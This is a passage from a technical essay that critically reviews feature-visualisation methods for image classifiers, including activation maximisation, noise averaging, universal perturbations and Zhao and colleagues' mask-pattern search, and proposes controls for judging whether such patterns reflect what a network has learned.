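Without a penalty or other constraint, the method usually produces nothing a person can recognise. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet. Starting from random noise, gradient ascent soon reaches an image that looks like coloured static but that the network confidently classifies as a bell pepper. Such images are high-frequency, meaning their values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Starting from a photograph of a school bus, gradient ascent can produce an adversarial example, an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network classifies as an ostrich.

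The number of pixels explains much of this. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the search moves each value by a small amount $\delta$ in whichever direction helps, the logit rises by about

$$\Delta S_c \approx \delta \sum_i |g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for value $i$. Suppose the entries have an average size of 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.01, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The logit then rises by about 1.5, enough to multiply the odds of the target class against any unaffected rival by 4.5. No single change is visible, and nothing makes neighbouring pixels move in the same direction. Drawing a pepper would also raise the logit, but it would require thousands of pixels to change together, and the steepest route uphill doesn't go that way.

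The network does respond to the static, even though people cannot interpret it. This result leaves open whether the network would also respond to a drawing of a pepper.

### What each remedy puts into the picture

Researchers have tried many ways to make the optimisation produce readable images. Each method favours some images over others independently of the network, so part of the finished image always comes from the method.

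Blurring is the easiest case to work out. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the search blurs the image slightly before adding each gradient step:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon \, \nabla a(x_t)$$

where $r$ is the blur and $a$ is the score to maximise. Suppose that one blur leaves a fraction $b$ of some component of the image, and that the gradient keeps adding the same amount $\epsilon g$ of it. The component settles at $\epsilon g/(1-b)$. A broad patch of colour that keeps 99% of its strength under each blur builds up to $100\,\epsilon g$, whereas a fine stripe that keeps half reaches only $2\,\epsilon g$. The broad patch ends up fifty times stronger even if the network's gradient favours both equally. The colours and rough outlines in a blurred class image may well reflect the network, but the absence of fine texture reflects the blur.

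Zhao and colleagues used total variation to smooth their masks. Here it penalises differences between neighbouring pixel values in the image itself. This favours flat areas, so a flat area may mean only that detail there would have raised the class score too little to offset the penalty.

Another remedy is to shift the image randomly by a few pixels before each step. The search may also rotate or rescale it. Detail that works only when exactly aligned with the network's filters helps on one step and hurts on the next, so it tends to cancel out. Of the simple remedies, this one lets the network determine the most about the image, because it requires only that the effect survive movement. It still biases the result, though. For a score that is a weighted sum of pixels, averaging over shifts is exactly the same as blurring the weights, and any real sensitivity to position disappears along with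 the artefacts.

Nguyen and colleagues list methods that concentrate changes near the centre of the image, or that start from an average of real training images. These methods produce more coherent objects than simpler methods, which scatter pepper fragments over the image. But they also more or less supply the result in advance. Concentrating changes near the centre makes the object appear there, and an average of training photographs already contains a faint version of whatever they have in common.

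Another approach treats a picture as a sum of waves, from very broad to very fine, and adjusts the waves (their Fourier parameters) instead of the pixels. The set of possible images stays the same, but the search reaches different ones because changing one broad wave changes thousands of pixels together. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes this as one of the most widely used approaches. It also describes MACO, a later method that fixes the strength of every wave at the level found in a typical photograph and adjusts only the phases (where the crests fall). The natural-looking balance of coarse and fine detail in a MACO image therefore comes from the method, and the network influences only how that detail is arranged.

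Generative priors go furthest. Nguyen and colleagues describe their own earlier method, in which a second network, the generator, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. They trained the generator to produce images that look like ImageNet photographs, and the search then adjusts the code until the generated image strongly activates the classifier:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; a(G(h)) - R(h)$$

The images have natural colours and whole, plausible objects. They also look much like the nine validation photographs that activate the same unit most, which is less encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues think of the generator as a general painter that can faithfully portray whatever the classifier has learned. But if the classifier responds only to shiny green skin, a generator trained on photographs will probably still produce a whole pepper, because such skin rarely appears in those photographs except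 on whole peppers. Görgün and colleagues object more generally that nobody can tell which parts of such an image come from the classifier and which from the generator. One could learn more by running the same generator against a classifier known to ignore overall shape and checking whether whole peppers still appear.

*VITAL* adjusts the image until activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those produced by real photographs, rather than making a unit respond as strongly as possible. It does not use a generator. For a class image, the photographs are a random selection from that class. The method sorts the activations in each feature map and matches them by rank, smallest with smallest and largest with largest. For example, if a feature map has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 on the generated image, and 1.0, 0.1 and 0.4 on the reference, the targets for the three positions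 are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.4, and the mean squared difference is 0.01. An image full of repeated pepper fragments would score badly because its "pepper skin" maps would have too many high values.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-50 and on newer designs, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On these networks, both Fourier-based ascent and MACO produced highly repetitive images. *VITAL* produced much more recognisable ones, although it too had trouble with complicated spatial arrangements. In its basic form, however, the method copies the statistics of photographs of the class, including any background that activates the network without affecting its decision. The researchers reduce this problem by weighting activations by their relevance to the target unit, mainly when they visualise units inside the network. A recognisable pepper from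 this method shows that the network's features can represent a pepper, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier needs the whole pepper.

### Averaged noise and filled gaps

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) use a technique from experiments on human vision instead of gradients. They feed a network many images of pure noise, group the images by the class the network assigns, and average each group. All the noise images together average to uniform grey, so any structure in a group's average must come from how the network classifies the images. For a classifier that computes a simple weighted sum, the average points in the direction of the weights. For a deep network, it is a rough linear approximation.

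Borji and Lin first tested a small convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of small, centred handwritten digits. With one million noise images, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. The network classified most of the noise as 8, but it classified the average for 8 as 2. On CIFAR-10, the averages didn't resemble their classes. Borji and Lin suggest this is because the objects in CIFAR-10 are not aligned the way digits are.

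They also measured how much information the averages contain by comparing each test image with all ten averages and choosing the class whose average matched best. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Template for each class | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of white noise | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Average of structured noise | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| Average training image | 63.1% | 28.7% |

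For the structured noise, Borji and Lin built random images from components derived from training images. The averages looked more like the target classes than before, including on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 templates classified slightly worse. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, produced noise averages on MNIST that did not look like digits, but as templates they reached 47.6% accuracy, far above the convolutional network's 25.8%. An average's resemblance to a class is evidently separate from the information it carries about that class, and claims about what a network has learned depend on the information. The comparison also undermines the researchers' suggestion that convolutional networks may share mechanisms with human vision because their averages make sense to people.

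The method scales badly. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes, and the templates reached 0.18% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The tests used 32 by 32 images on networks trained on 224 by 224 ones, so they may understate how well the method works. Even so, we can learn little about how a network handles photographs from the class it assigns to a noise image, because noise images are so unlike photographs.

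In *Fill in the Blanks*, Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues (2024) start from a real image and hide part of it, typically a quarter of the pixels in two-by-two blocks. They compute the gradient that would improve the network's prediction, keep it only at the hidden positions, and turn it into black and white with a threshold. In one version, they average the updates from more than 10,000 random choices of hidden blocks. In another, they hide four different quarters in turn and fill each before moving to the next, so none of the original pixels remain.

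The fills on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) look convincingly like digits and garments. A small residual network correctly classified 99% of the MNIST images made with random hiding and 93% of those made in four stages. Deelaka and colleagues take these figures as confirmation that the images resemble their classes to the network. But they made the fills by following the network's own gradient, and the static that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper would pass the same test. The fills also depend heavily on the starting image. When three quarters of a handwritten 3 is visible, the gradient only has to indicate how to complete it. Even in the four-stage version, each fill depends on what was there before. Without the threshold, the fills contain traces that may belong to other classes.

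*Rethinking Interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) presents input-agnostic saliency mapping, a method intermediate between building a class image and attacking the classifier. It starts with a black image. At each step, it combines the current image with 128 sample pictures, averages the gradients towards the target class, and uses that average to update the image while limiting its overall strength. A second stage removes parts of the image that are unimportant according to the network's late feature maps. Two rounds of both stages took 14 to 19 minutes per image and produced recognisable results for ten ImageNet classes.

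To test whether other networks recognise the images, Akhtar and Jalwana devised a score from 0.1 to 1 for those ten classes only. Images made with ResNet-50 scored 0.99 on ResNet-50, 0.94 on DenseNet-121 and 0.69 on VGG-16. The scores on the other two networks are more informative because they show that the images don't depend entirely on the quirks of one network. In networks with backdoors, the images for the attacker's chosen class also contained visible traces of the trigger.

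This procedure searches for a single image of limited strength that moves many different pictures towards one class. A targeted universal adversarial perturbation could be described the same way, though its purpose is different.

### Universal perturbations and learned canvases

Zhao and colleagues compared their patterns with universal perturbations. They computed a separate perturbation for each target class, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8, 16 or 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the mean predictive power for the 5% mask patterns and the plain success rate for the perturbations.

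| Dataset | Perturbation, strength 8 | Strength 16 | Strength 32 | 5% mask pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.621 | 0.967 | 0.982 | 0.609 |
| ImageNet | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.944 | 0.623 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their patterns are about as predictive as perturbations of strength 8. This is roughly right on CIFAR-10, but they divided the patterns' success rates by the network's accuracy and didn't do the same for the perturbations. Judging by the class-by-class results, the patterns' predictive power of 0.623 on ImageNet corresponds to a success rate of roughly 0.45, clearly below the perturbations' 0.607. The perturbations also had an advantage on CIFAR-10, because they were computed on the entire test set, while the mask search used only a fifth of it.

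No obvious measure equates a faint change to every pixel with a complete replacement of 5% of them. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of strength 8 can change the image by a total of up to 24,576 levels (3,072 values times 8). A 51-pixel pattern can change it by at most 39,015 levels (153 values times 255), and in practice by much less. The two budgets are of the same order by this measure, but other measures would give different answers.

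The CIFAR-10 perturbations contained recognisable structures from the target objects, though less cleanly than the mask patterns did. The ImageNet perturbations were more abstract. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference between perturbations and mask patterns by saying that perturbations explore the network's "unlearned" space, low-probability pockets where it is vulnerable, while their own search has to find "well-learned" pixels.

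This is partly right, because a mask search has much less freedom to exploit odd responses than a search that can adjust every value. But that doesn't mean the network has learned the result well. Zhao and colleagues offer no measure of how well a network has learned a region, apart from which method found it and whether the result looks like an object. Predictive power can't be the measure, because the stronger perturbations have more of it.

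The claim is hard to sustain if "unlearned" means that the network acquired no such response in training, because all of its responses come from its trained weights. Zhao and colleagues themselves cite work by Ilyas and others arguing that networks learn features that help to predict the class but are sensitive to small perturbations. Adversarial perturbations would then exploit something the network had learned but people cannot see. Zhang and colleagues (2020) also treat universal perturbations as features, not as gaps in the network's knowledge. The object structures in the CIFAR-10 perturbations fit this view better than they fit the idea of unlearned space.

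The word could also mean "unlike anything in the training data". Universal perturbations certainly produce such images, and so does pasting 51 white pixels over an image of a frog.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the loss of their basic search but let the search change the canvas along with the mask. The search starts from a photograph that the classifier confidently recognises as the target class, then alternates between five steps on the mask and five on the canvas. On CIFAR-10, the results still contained shapes, though sometimes only part of the object, such as a deer's antlers. On ImageNet, the results had no meaningful shape, and most of the chosen pixels moved to the four corners of the picture.

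| Class | Fixed canvas | Learned canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane (CIFAR-10) | 0.745 | 0.760 |
| Deer (CIFAR-10) | 0.698 | 0.659 |
| Frog (CIFAR-10) | 0.383 | 0.515 |
| Tabby (ImageNet) | 0.547 | 0.164 |
| Analog clock (ImageNet) | 0.711 | 0.667 |
| Bagel (ImageNet) | 1.000 | 0.816 |

Zhao and colleagues say that the pixels move to the corners because those regions are the most under-learned and vulnerable, so the search can reduce its loss most easily there. The scores don't support this. If the network were easiest to fool in the corners, patterns there should work especially well, but all three ImageNet patterns became less predictive, and the "tabby" pattern lost more than two thirds of its power.

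A lower score is odd, because a search that can change the canvas can also leave it alone, so a perfect search would reach a loss at least as low as with the fixed canvas. This search either got stuck in a poor solution or found a good one made of many faint pixels, which the final threshold destroyed. Zhao and colleagues give related reasons for the weak scores, among them that the pattern keeps only 5% of the altered canvas. None of these reasons requires the corners to be under-learned. One could test that claim by allowing the same small perturbation in a corner and in the centre of the same images and comparing the success rates.

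When the search can alter the canvas, high-resolution patterns no longer look like objects, though some keep most of their effect. This suggests that the recognisable shapes in the original ImageNet patterns come in large part from the photographs that supplied the pixels.

### How reliable the images are

Critics of activation maximisation have provided the kind of independent measure that the well-learned/unlearned distinction needs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes a class image in the same way as real photographs of the class. They used rank correlation to compare activations in each layer of Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first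 two thirds of the network, the class images scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for an artificial cat resembled those for real cats about as little as the activations for a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat has different edges and colours from a photograph but still shows a cat. But the low scores extended into middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where differences are harder to dismiss as harmless. Zhao and colleagues could have run the same test on images with their patterns pasted on. If the pasted patterns activated the middle layers as real ships do, and universal perturbations didn't, "well-learned" would have a meaning that doesn't depend on the search method.

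Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its class images show almost anything. They started with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts, and trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Their circuit in effect computes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

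with a very large constant $k$. On a photograph, $E$ is 1, the first term vanishes, and $A$ responds to feathers. During activation maximisation, $E$ is 0 from the first noise image onwards, so the second term vanishes and the search draws a donut. When they rewired the whole last layer of Inception-V1 like this, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick needs no classifier. It adds units to ResNet-50 that stay silent on photographs and switch on only at the much higher activations that synthetic images reach. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical images, with no change in accuracy.

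Geirhos and colleagues concede that most networks have not been tampered with. The circuits show that a class image can be completely unrelated to how a network behaves on photographs, and the layer comparison suggests that the two are partly unrelated in an ordinary network.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general limit on how well activation maximisation can predict a unit's response to a new photograph. Suppose the response $f$ lies between 0 and 1, and that perfect activation maximisation finds the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with both values. Always guessing the midpoint between those values gives an error of at most half the range. No other way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that $f$ is a neural network fitted to training data. For every such function, there is another with the same two extreme images that the guess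 gets wrong by at least half the range.

The theorem rules out guarantees, which are a demanding standard, but it doesn't show that the images are usually misleading. Defenders of the method can also point out that they never claimed it was enough alone. Geirhos and colleagues quote Olah and others, who developed the technique that Geirhos's group tested, as writing in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Olah and others advised combining it with examples from the dataset. The critics take a fairly similar position, calling the images useful for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

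The mathematical argument applies less to mask patterns, because their predictive power comes from thousands of different photographs rather than one extreme image. But they are still collages that no photographer would produce, and the network may process them differently from ordinary photographs.

More recent work uses the method while acknowledging these doubts. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) cite the critique by Geirhos and others and a 2021 finding by Zimmermann and others that synthetic images explain little more than strongly activating photographs do. They still use visualisation to examine directions in ResNet-50's activations that supposedly represent concepts such as "horse", because classification accuracy was an even worse guide to what these directions represent. Probes trained without any examples of the concept averaged 74% accuracy, against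 81% for normal ones. *SALVE* (2025) combines a contrast penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into a small number of active features.

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) applied the method to the human brain. They used activations from Inception V3 to predict brain-scan responses, then generated images that should strongly activate individual small volumes of visual cortex. The images' visual characteristics matched, at least qualitatively, what was already known about those regions. Researchers studying artificial networks seldom have such prior knowledge to check a class image against.

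## Whether different canvases give the same pattern

Zhao and colleagues ran their mask search on four types of canvas to see how much a pattern depends on the image it comes from. A positive canvas is a photograph of the target class that the network classifies correctly with great confidence. A negative canvas shows something else that the network confidently misclassifies as the target class, such as a dog classified as a cat. A random canvas is any photograph from the dataset, and a white canvas is entirely white.

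The most informative match is between a white canvas and a photograph. A match between positive and negative canvases means less, because Zhao and colleagues choose both by the network's confidence in the target class. A negative canvas for "cat" therefore probably contains something that the network treats as cat-like, and it would not be surprising if a cat and a cat-like dog gave similar patterns. Random canvases don't have this problem, although on CIFAR-10 about one in ten will show the target class by chance.

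### What the two versions report

Zhao and colleagues interpreted the comparison differently in the January and February 2021 versions of their paper. In January, they reported that CIFAR-10 patterns from different canvases share common shapes, illustrated this with three classes, and concluded that the network has learned consistent information about each class. In February, they described the patterns as quite similar on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, and concluded from the difference that the network has learned more than one pattern per class, especially on a dataset as varied as ImageNet. They added that even when the shapes are similar, their details and positions can be quite different.

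Zhao and colleagues also compared how predictive the patterns from each type of canvas were. In the January version of the paper, patterns from white canvases scored highest on CIFAR-10 but less well on ImageNet. In the February version, they describe the mean scores as similar across canvas types and all the patterns as highly predictive.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that the search succeeds on random canvases, which almost never show the target class because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. It can evidently find the 5% of pixels in a photograph of a teapot that make the network output "tench". This supports the claim that the patterns reflect the class and not just one photograph of it. But it also means that a canvas can score highly without containing the object, which makes it harder to interpret the patterns as parts of objects.

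White canvases may score highly on CIFAR-10 simply because, wherever brightening the background helps the target class, white helps most. Zhao and colleagues could have added a black canvas to test whether contrast explains the result.

Neither version reports using a canvas of random pixel values. In the February version, Zhao and colleagues mention "a random image", in which all pixels are equally important, as a possible good canvas, and they suggest trying noise in place of the nontarget images in future work. A noise canvas would have been a useful addition because it has no outlines or smooth regions for the search to pick up. An experimenter could also generate fifty different noise canvases and measure how far their patterns agree, which is impossible with white canvases because they are all identical.

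### When agreement and disagreement both count as learning

In the January version, similar patterns across canvases are taken as evidence that the network has learned something consistent, whereas in the February version dissimilar patterns are taken as evidence that it has learned several things. Each inference is reasonable on its own, but if both results support the claim that the network has learned something, comparing canvases can't provide evidence against that claim.

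The missing alternative is that the canvas largely decides what the pattern looks like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | Chance that patterns look similar | Chance that they look different |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned one pattern for the class | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The network learned several patterns for the class | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The canvas decides the pattern | 0.2 | 0.8 |

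Similar patterns favour a single learned pattern over the canvas explanation by four to one. Different patterns only slightly favour the canvas explanation over the remaining one (0.8 against 0.7). The CIFAR-10 result is therefore evidence for a single learned pattern, if the patterns are as similar as Zhao and colleagues judge them to be, but we can infer almost nothing from the ImageNet result about how many patterns the network learned. Zhao and colleagues also mention that some patterns noticeably resemble their canvases, except for those from white canvases, which contain nothing to resemble.

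The ImageNet comparison could have been informative if it had started from a falsifiable prediction of what several learned patterns would look like. If the network has learned three patterns for "analog clock", the patterns from thirty canvases should fall into about three groups, with high similarity within groups and low similarity between them. Thirty more canvases should add members to these groups and produce few or no new ones. If the canvas determines the pattern instead, there should be no clear groups, and new canvases should keep producing new patterns.

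### Canvases of the same type

Positive canvases for the same class also give patterns that vary widely in strength. The table summarises Zhao and colleagues' scores for the five most confidently recognised photographs of five CIFAR-10 classes, at a pattern size of 5%.

| Class | Most confident photograph | Lowest of five | Average of five | Highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.473 | 0.392 | 0.598 | 0.745 |
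| Bird | 0.665 | 0.220 | 0.514 | 0.665 |
| Deer | 0.622 | 0.511 | 0.609 | 0.698 |
| Frog | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.283 | 0.383 |
| Ship | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.444 | 0.589 |
| Mean | 0.441 | 0.304 | 0.490 | 0.616 |

The main results are the best of five tries, so they correspond to the right-hand column. An unlucky photograph gives only about 0.30. Scores within a class have a standard deviation of about 0.12, as do the five class averages, so the choice of photograph matters roughly as much as the choice of class. The network's confidence is a poor guide to which photograph will work, since the most confidently recognised one gave the best pattern only for "bird" and the worst of the five for "frog". Scores vary in ImageNet classes too, from 0.511 to 1.271 for "hook" but only from 0.590 to 0.713 for "slot".

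This makes small differences between canvas types hard to interpret. If a comparison uses one photograph of each type for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a standard deviation of 0.12 gives the difference between two photographic types a standard error of about 0.055, so gaps of up to about 0.1 could easily be due to chance. If the search instead had five photographs to choose from, white canvases were at a disadvantage because all five white images were identical, which would make their lead on CIFAR-10 more impressive than it looks.

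Two "airplane" patterns may look different because the network has learned two kinds of airplane, or because one is a bad pattern, scoring 0.392 to the other's 0.745. Comparing only patterns with similar scores would help to separate these cases.

### How much overlap is more than chance?

Zhao and colleagues judged the similarity of the patterns by eye, knowing the target classes. Their January illustration covers three of those classes. A blind matching test would take little effort and would show whether the resemblance survives when the viewer doesn't know what to look for. Someone who had never seen the labels would try to match each white-canvas pattern to the photograph pattern for the same class. With three classes, a person guessing would get all three right one time in six. Ten classes would make the test far more demanding, since a person guessing would get one match right on average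 and four or more only about 2% of the time.

Researchers could also measure the overlap between masks. If two 5% masks on CIFAR-10 each pick their 51 pixels at random, the expected number in common is

$$\frac{51 \times 51}{1024} \approx 2.5$$

Seven or more shared pixels would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Jaccard similarity, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, makes the overlap easier to compare across image sizes. For two random 5% masks, it is about 0.026 on either dataset. On ImageNet, that is about 125 shared pixels out of some 2,500 in each mask.

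This baseline is too easy to beat, because no mask search picks pixels uniformly. Suppose both searches favour the middle of the picture, perhaps because covering the middle hides the frog or truck in the nontarget image. If the pixels in both masks fall at random within the central 16 by 16 block, the expected overlap is 51 × 51 / 256, or about 10. That is four times the baseline of 2.5, even though the masks share only a preference for the middle. Clumping is a separate problem, because it makes large overlaps more likely by chance. Two solid squares of 7 by 7 pixels, placed at random on a CIFAR-10 image, overlap only about one time in five, but when they do, they share about 15 pixels on average.

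The overlap between patterns for different classes is a much better baseline. If the "ship" mask from a white canvas shares 12 pixels with the "ship" mask from a photograph, and 11 with the "frog" mask from a photograph, hardly any of the agreement is specific to ships. Both comparisons involve the same network, penalty, threshold and kinds of background, so any overlap these cause appears in both.

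Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a baseline of this sort when they studied directions in ResNet-50's activations. They compared the direction a probe learned for a concept with the direction learned by a probe that had never been trained on examples of it. The mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62. The baseline, which was the similarity between different but related concepts such as "sink" and "toilet", was 0.44.

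The two probes were so similar because they had learned the same wrong features. For the concept "car", images made by activation maximisation suggested that both responded to vegetation and pieces of road. Patterns from two canvases could likewise agree because both contain features that tend to appear with the object but aren't part of it.

Pixel overlap can also miss real similarity. If two masks contain the same one-pixel-wide vertical line, but one line is a single pixel further to the right, the lines share no pixels. Since Zhao and colleagues report that similar shapes appear in different positions, a fair comparison should slide one mask over the other and record the best overlap. Sliding also increases the overlap expected by chance. With shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, there are 121 positions, and the best overlap between two random masks is typically six or seven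 pixels instead of 2.5. The control pairs from different classes need the same sliding, or the comparison will be biased towards finding more similarity within classes.

### Changing the network

All of the canvases are tested on the same network, so agreement between them might come from its architecture or from an accident of its training. One control is to repeat the search on a ResNet-50 with random weights. Like the trained network, it applies each filter across the whole image and averages the results at the end, and it is given the same canvases. If its patterns agree across canvases as well as the trained network's do, the agreement isn't evidence of learning.

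An untrained network, however, may hardly respond to changes in the image, in which case the penalty would switch off most of the mask. A network trained on the same photographs with randomly shuffled labels might be a fairer control, because it would respond to images but its labels would not teach it to connect the shape of a ship with the class "ship".

Separately trained networks test whether the patterns depend on a particular training run. Zhao and colleagues report in the January version that patterns found on one network also work on another. In the February version, patterns from a normally trained ResNet-50 always transferred to one with a backdoor. The reverse failed, as one would expect of a trigger that only one of the networks had learned. (They define the transfer rate as predictive power on the source network divided by predictive power on the target network. Taken literally,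 this gives the highest rates to patterns that stop working, so they may have meant the inverse.)

The patterns transfer to other networks, so they are unlikely to depend on a quirk of one set of weights. They could still depend on something that all such networks learn from the same training photographs. Universal adversarial perturbations also often transfer between networks, even though they don't look like any recognisable object.

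Transfer differs from consistency. Transfer means that network B responds to a pattern found on network A, while consistency would mean that a fresh search on B finds a similar pattern. An experiment with two networks and two canvases could compare the influence of each by measuring how similar the patterns are when only the network changes and when only the canvas changes. If the patterns stay nearly the same across networks but change a lot across canvases, the canvas determines much of the pattern.

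### Whether a blank canvas is neutral

Zhao and colleagues believe a good canvas should be neutral or unbiased, and they count a white image as one. They also point to the white canvas as the clearest sign that their patterns are class-wise, because it has no relation to any photograph. But the network may still treat white pixels as information.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image covered, the wrong predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first, so the loss of important features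 can't be the main cause. The black squares themselves apparently counted as evidence for the new classes, and crossword puzzles do contain black squares.

A vision transformer avoided most of the problem because it can leave out patches, whereas a convolutional network has to receive a value for every pixel. But Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 became much less sensitive to blanked regions if they removed half of the patches at random during training.

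They also measured how much the choice of fill colour matters, using LIME with eight colours. LIME blanks out different combinations of regions and scores each region by how its absence affects the prediction. They compared the top-scoring regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours, using Jaccard similarity. For the ResNet-50, the explanations from different colours agreed little better than random ones did.

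These effects may be weaker in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Jain and colleagues covered large parts of the image with regular black squares, while a white-canvas pattern covers only 5% of it in an irregular arrangement. The predictive power also counts only changes to one chosen class, so a general tendency to output "maze" would raise the score for "maze" and hardly any other class. But white itself could be evidence for some classes, for instance if many of their training photographs show the object on a white background. A simple check would be to paste white pixels over 5% of the image in the arrangement found for another class, and count how often the network outputs the original target. Running the white-canvas search on a network retrained with missing patches would be more thorough.

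The eight-colour comparison would also be easy to repeat with mask searches, but its results would need careful interpretation. A white canvas can only brighten the picture beneath it and a black one can only darken it. Suppose that the network recognises ships as a dark hull against a bright sky. Take a background value of 0.5 everywhere, a gradient of +0.04 in the sky and one of −0.04 in the hull. The product of gradient and difference is then:

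| Region | White canvas (difference +0.5) | Black canvas (difference −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Hull | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The search keeps the sky on a white canvas and the hull on a black one. As long as the gradients keep their signs, the two masks share no pixels, even though the network has learned a single consistent feature. Low overlap between canvases is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned several patterns. The same applies to a white canvas and a photograph wherever the photograph is darker than the backgrounds. Comparing the finished composites could reveal agreement that the masks miss, because both composites would show a bright sky and a dark hull to some degree.

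### The same question in activation maximisation

Erhan and others found in 2009 that activation maximisation usually produced the same final image from different random starting images, according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016). Erhan's group studied small networks trained on handwritten digits.

Later networks gave more varied results. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, started the search from four different noise images for each of several units. The four results differed in geometry and style but usually had a recognisable theme. One unit, for example, produced what looked like four different vehicle wheels. Mahendran and Vedaldi treat this variation as information about which differences have little effect on a unit's response.

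That reading only works if the four images are equally good solutions. If one search got stuck halfway, its image would differ for reasons unrelated to the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi checked this for a related task called inversion, in which the search reconstructs a photograph from the activations it produced in one layer. They ran the search from 24 starts for each of 24 photographs. At all but the strongest smoothing setting, the reconstruction errors for the same photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. The reconstructions were therefore almost equally successful, and the differences between them could reasonably count as things the layer doesn't record. For the strongest setting, which they used for the deepest layers and for the wheels, they relied on a weaker check: the network usually assigned a reconstruction to the same class as the original photograph.

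Zhao and colleagues' positive canvases fail the equivalent test by a wide margin, since their "airplane" scores differ by nearly a factor of two. The differences between their patterns therefore can't be read as things the network ignores, or as separate patterns that it has learned equally well.

Nguyen and colleagues chose their starting images to bring out different aspects of a class. They passed the roughly 1,300 training images of a class through a version of AlexNet, reduced the 4,096 activations of a late layer to two dimensions, and sorted the images into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and ran activation maximisation from that average. The resulting images for the "bell pepper" unit included a single red pepper on white, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for "movie theater" included rows of seats and the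 outside of the building, and those for "grocery store" included shelves of produce, a cashier and a shopfront.

This makes it plausible that a network responds to several different patterns for one ImageNet class, as Zhao and colleagues concluded in February. A network that recognises both the inside and the outside of a cinema has to do something like this. But the experiment also shows that the starting image can strongly affect the result. Some of the finished "grocery store" images kept so much of the fruit from their starting average that the network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second, even though the search had been optimising for "grocery store" throughout. Nguyen and colleagues also set the number of clusters to ten for every class, so getting ten images doesn't mean that the network distinguishes ten kinds of grocery store.

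One could measure the influence of the starting image by beginning a search for one class with an image of another, such as a search for "grocery store" that starts from the average of a cluster of convertibles. If the search ends with shelves of produce, the starting image did not determine the content of the result. If it ends with a row of cars that the network classifies as a grocery store, then much of the variety in the ten original images comes from the averages they started from. The equivalent for a mask search is a random canvas, and Zhao and colleagues already have those patterns. Comparing the random-canvas patterns for a class with each other, and with the patterns that the same photographs give for other classes, would test consistency better than comparing two confidently recognised photographs of the same thing.

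## What the patterns show about shape, texture and colour

Zhao and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ordinary photographs learn abstract shapes for each class, along with some texture, in which they include colour. They argue that the search picks pixel positions that work for the class as a whole, so the shape of the pattern reflects the network. The colours come from the canvas, because the search can't change them. They add that the L1 penalty only limits how many pixels the mask keeps and doesn't favour shape over texture. They reason that if the patterns still contain little texture, the network must be sensitive to where the pixels are.

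### Positions and colours are hard to separate

The mask has one value per pixel, so the search has to take a pixel's red, green and blue together or leave all three. But it keeps a canvas pixel only if its colour helps the target class more than the colour it replaces, so a pattern's colours can also reflect what the network has learned. Zhao and colleagues partly accept this in their appendix, where they write that a pattern's colour reflects learned texture "to some extent".

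The shape of a pattern can also come from the canvas. Suppose a network treats green anywhere in the picture as evidence for "frog" and ignores outlines. If the canvas shows a green frog on a brown leaf, the search will keep pixels from the frog because they are green. The pattern will look like a frog, or part of one, although the network has learned only a colour.

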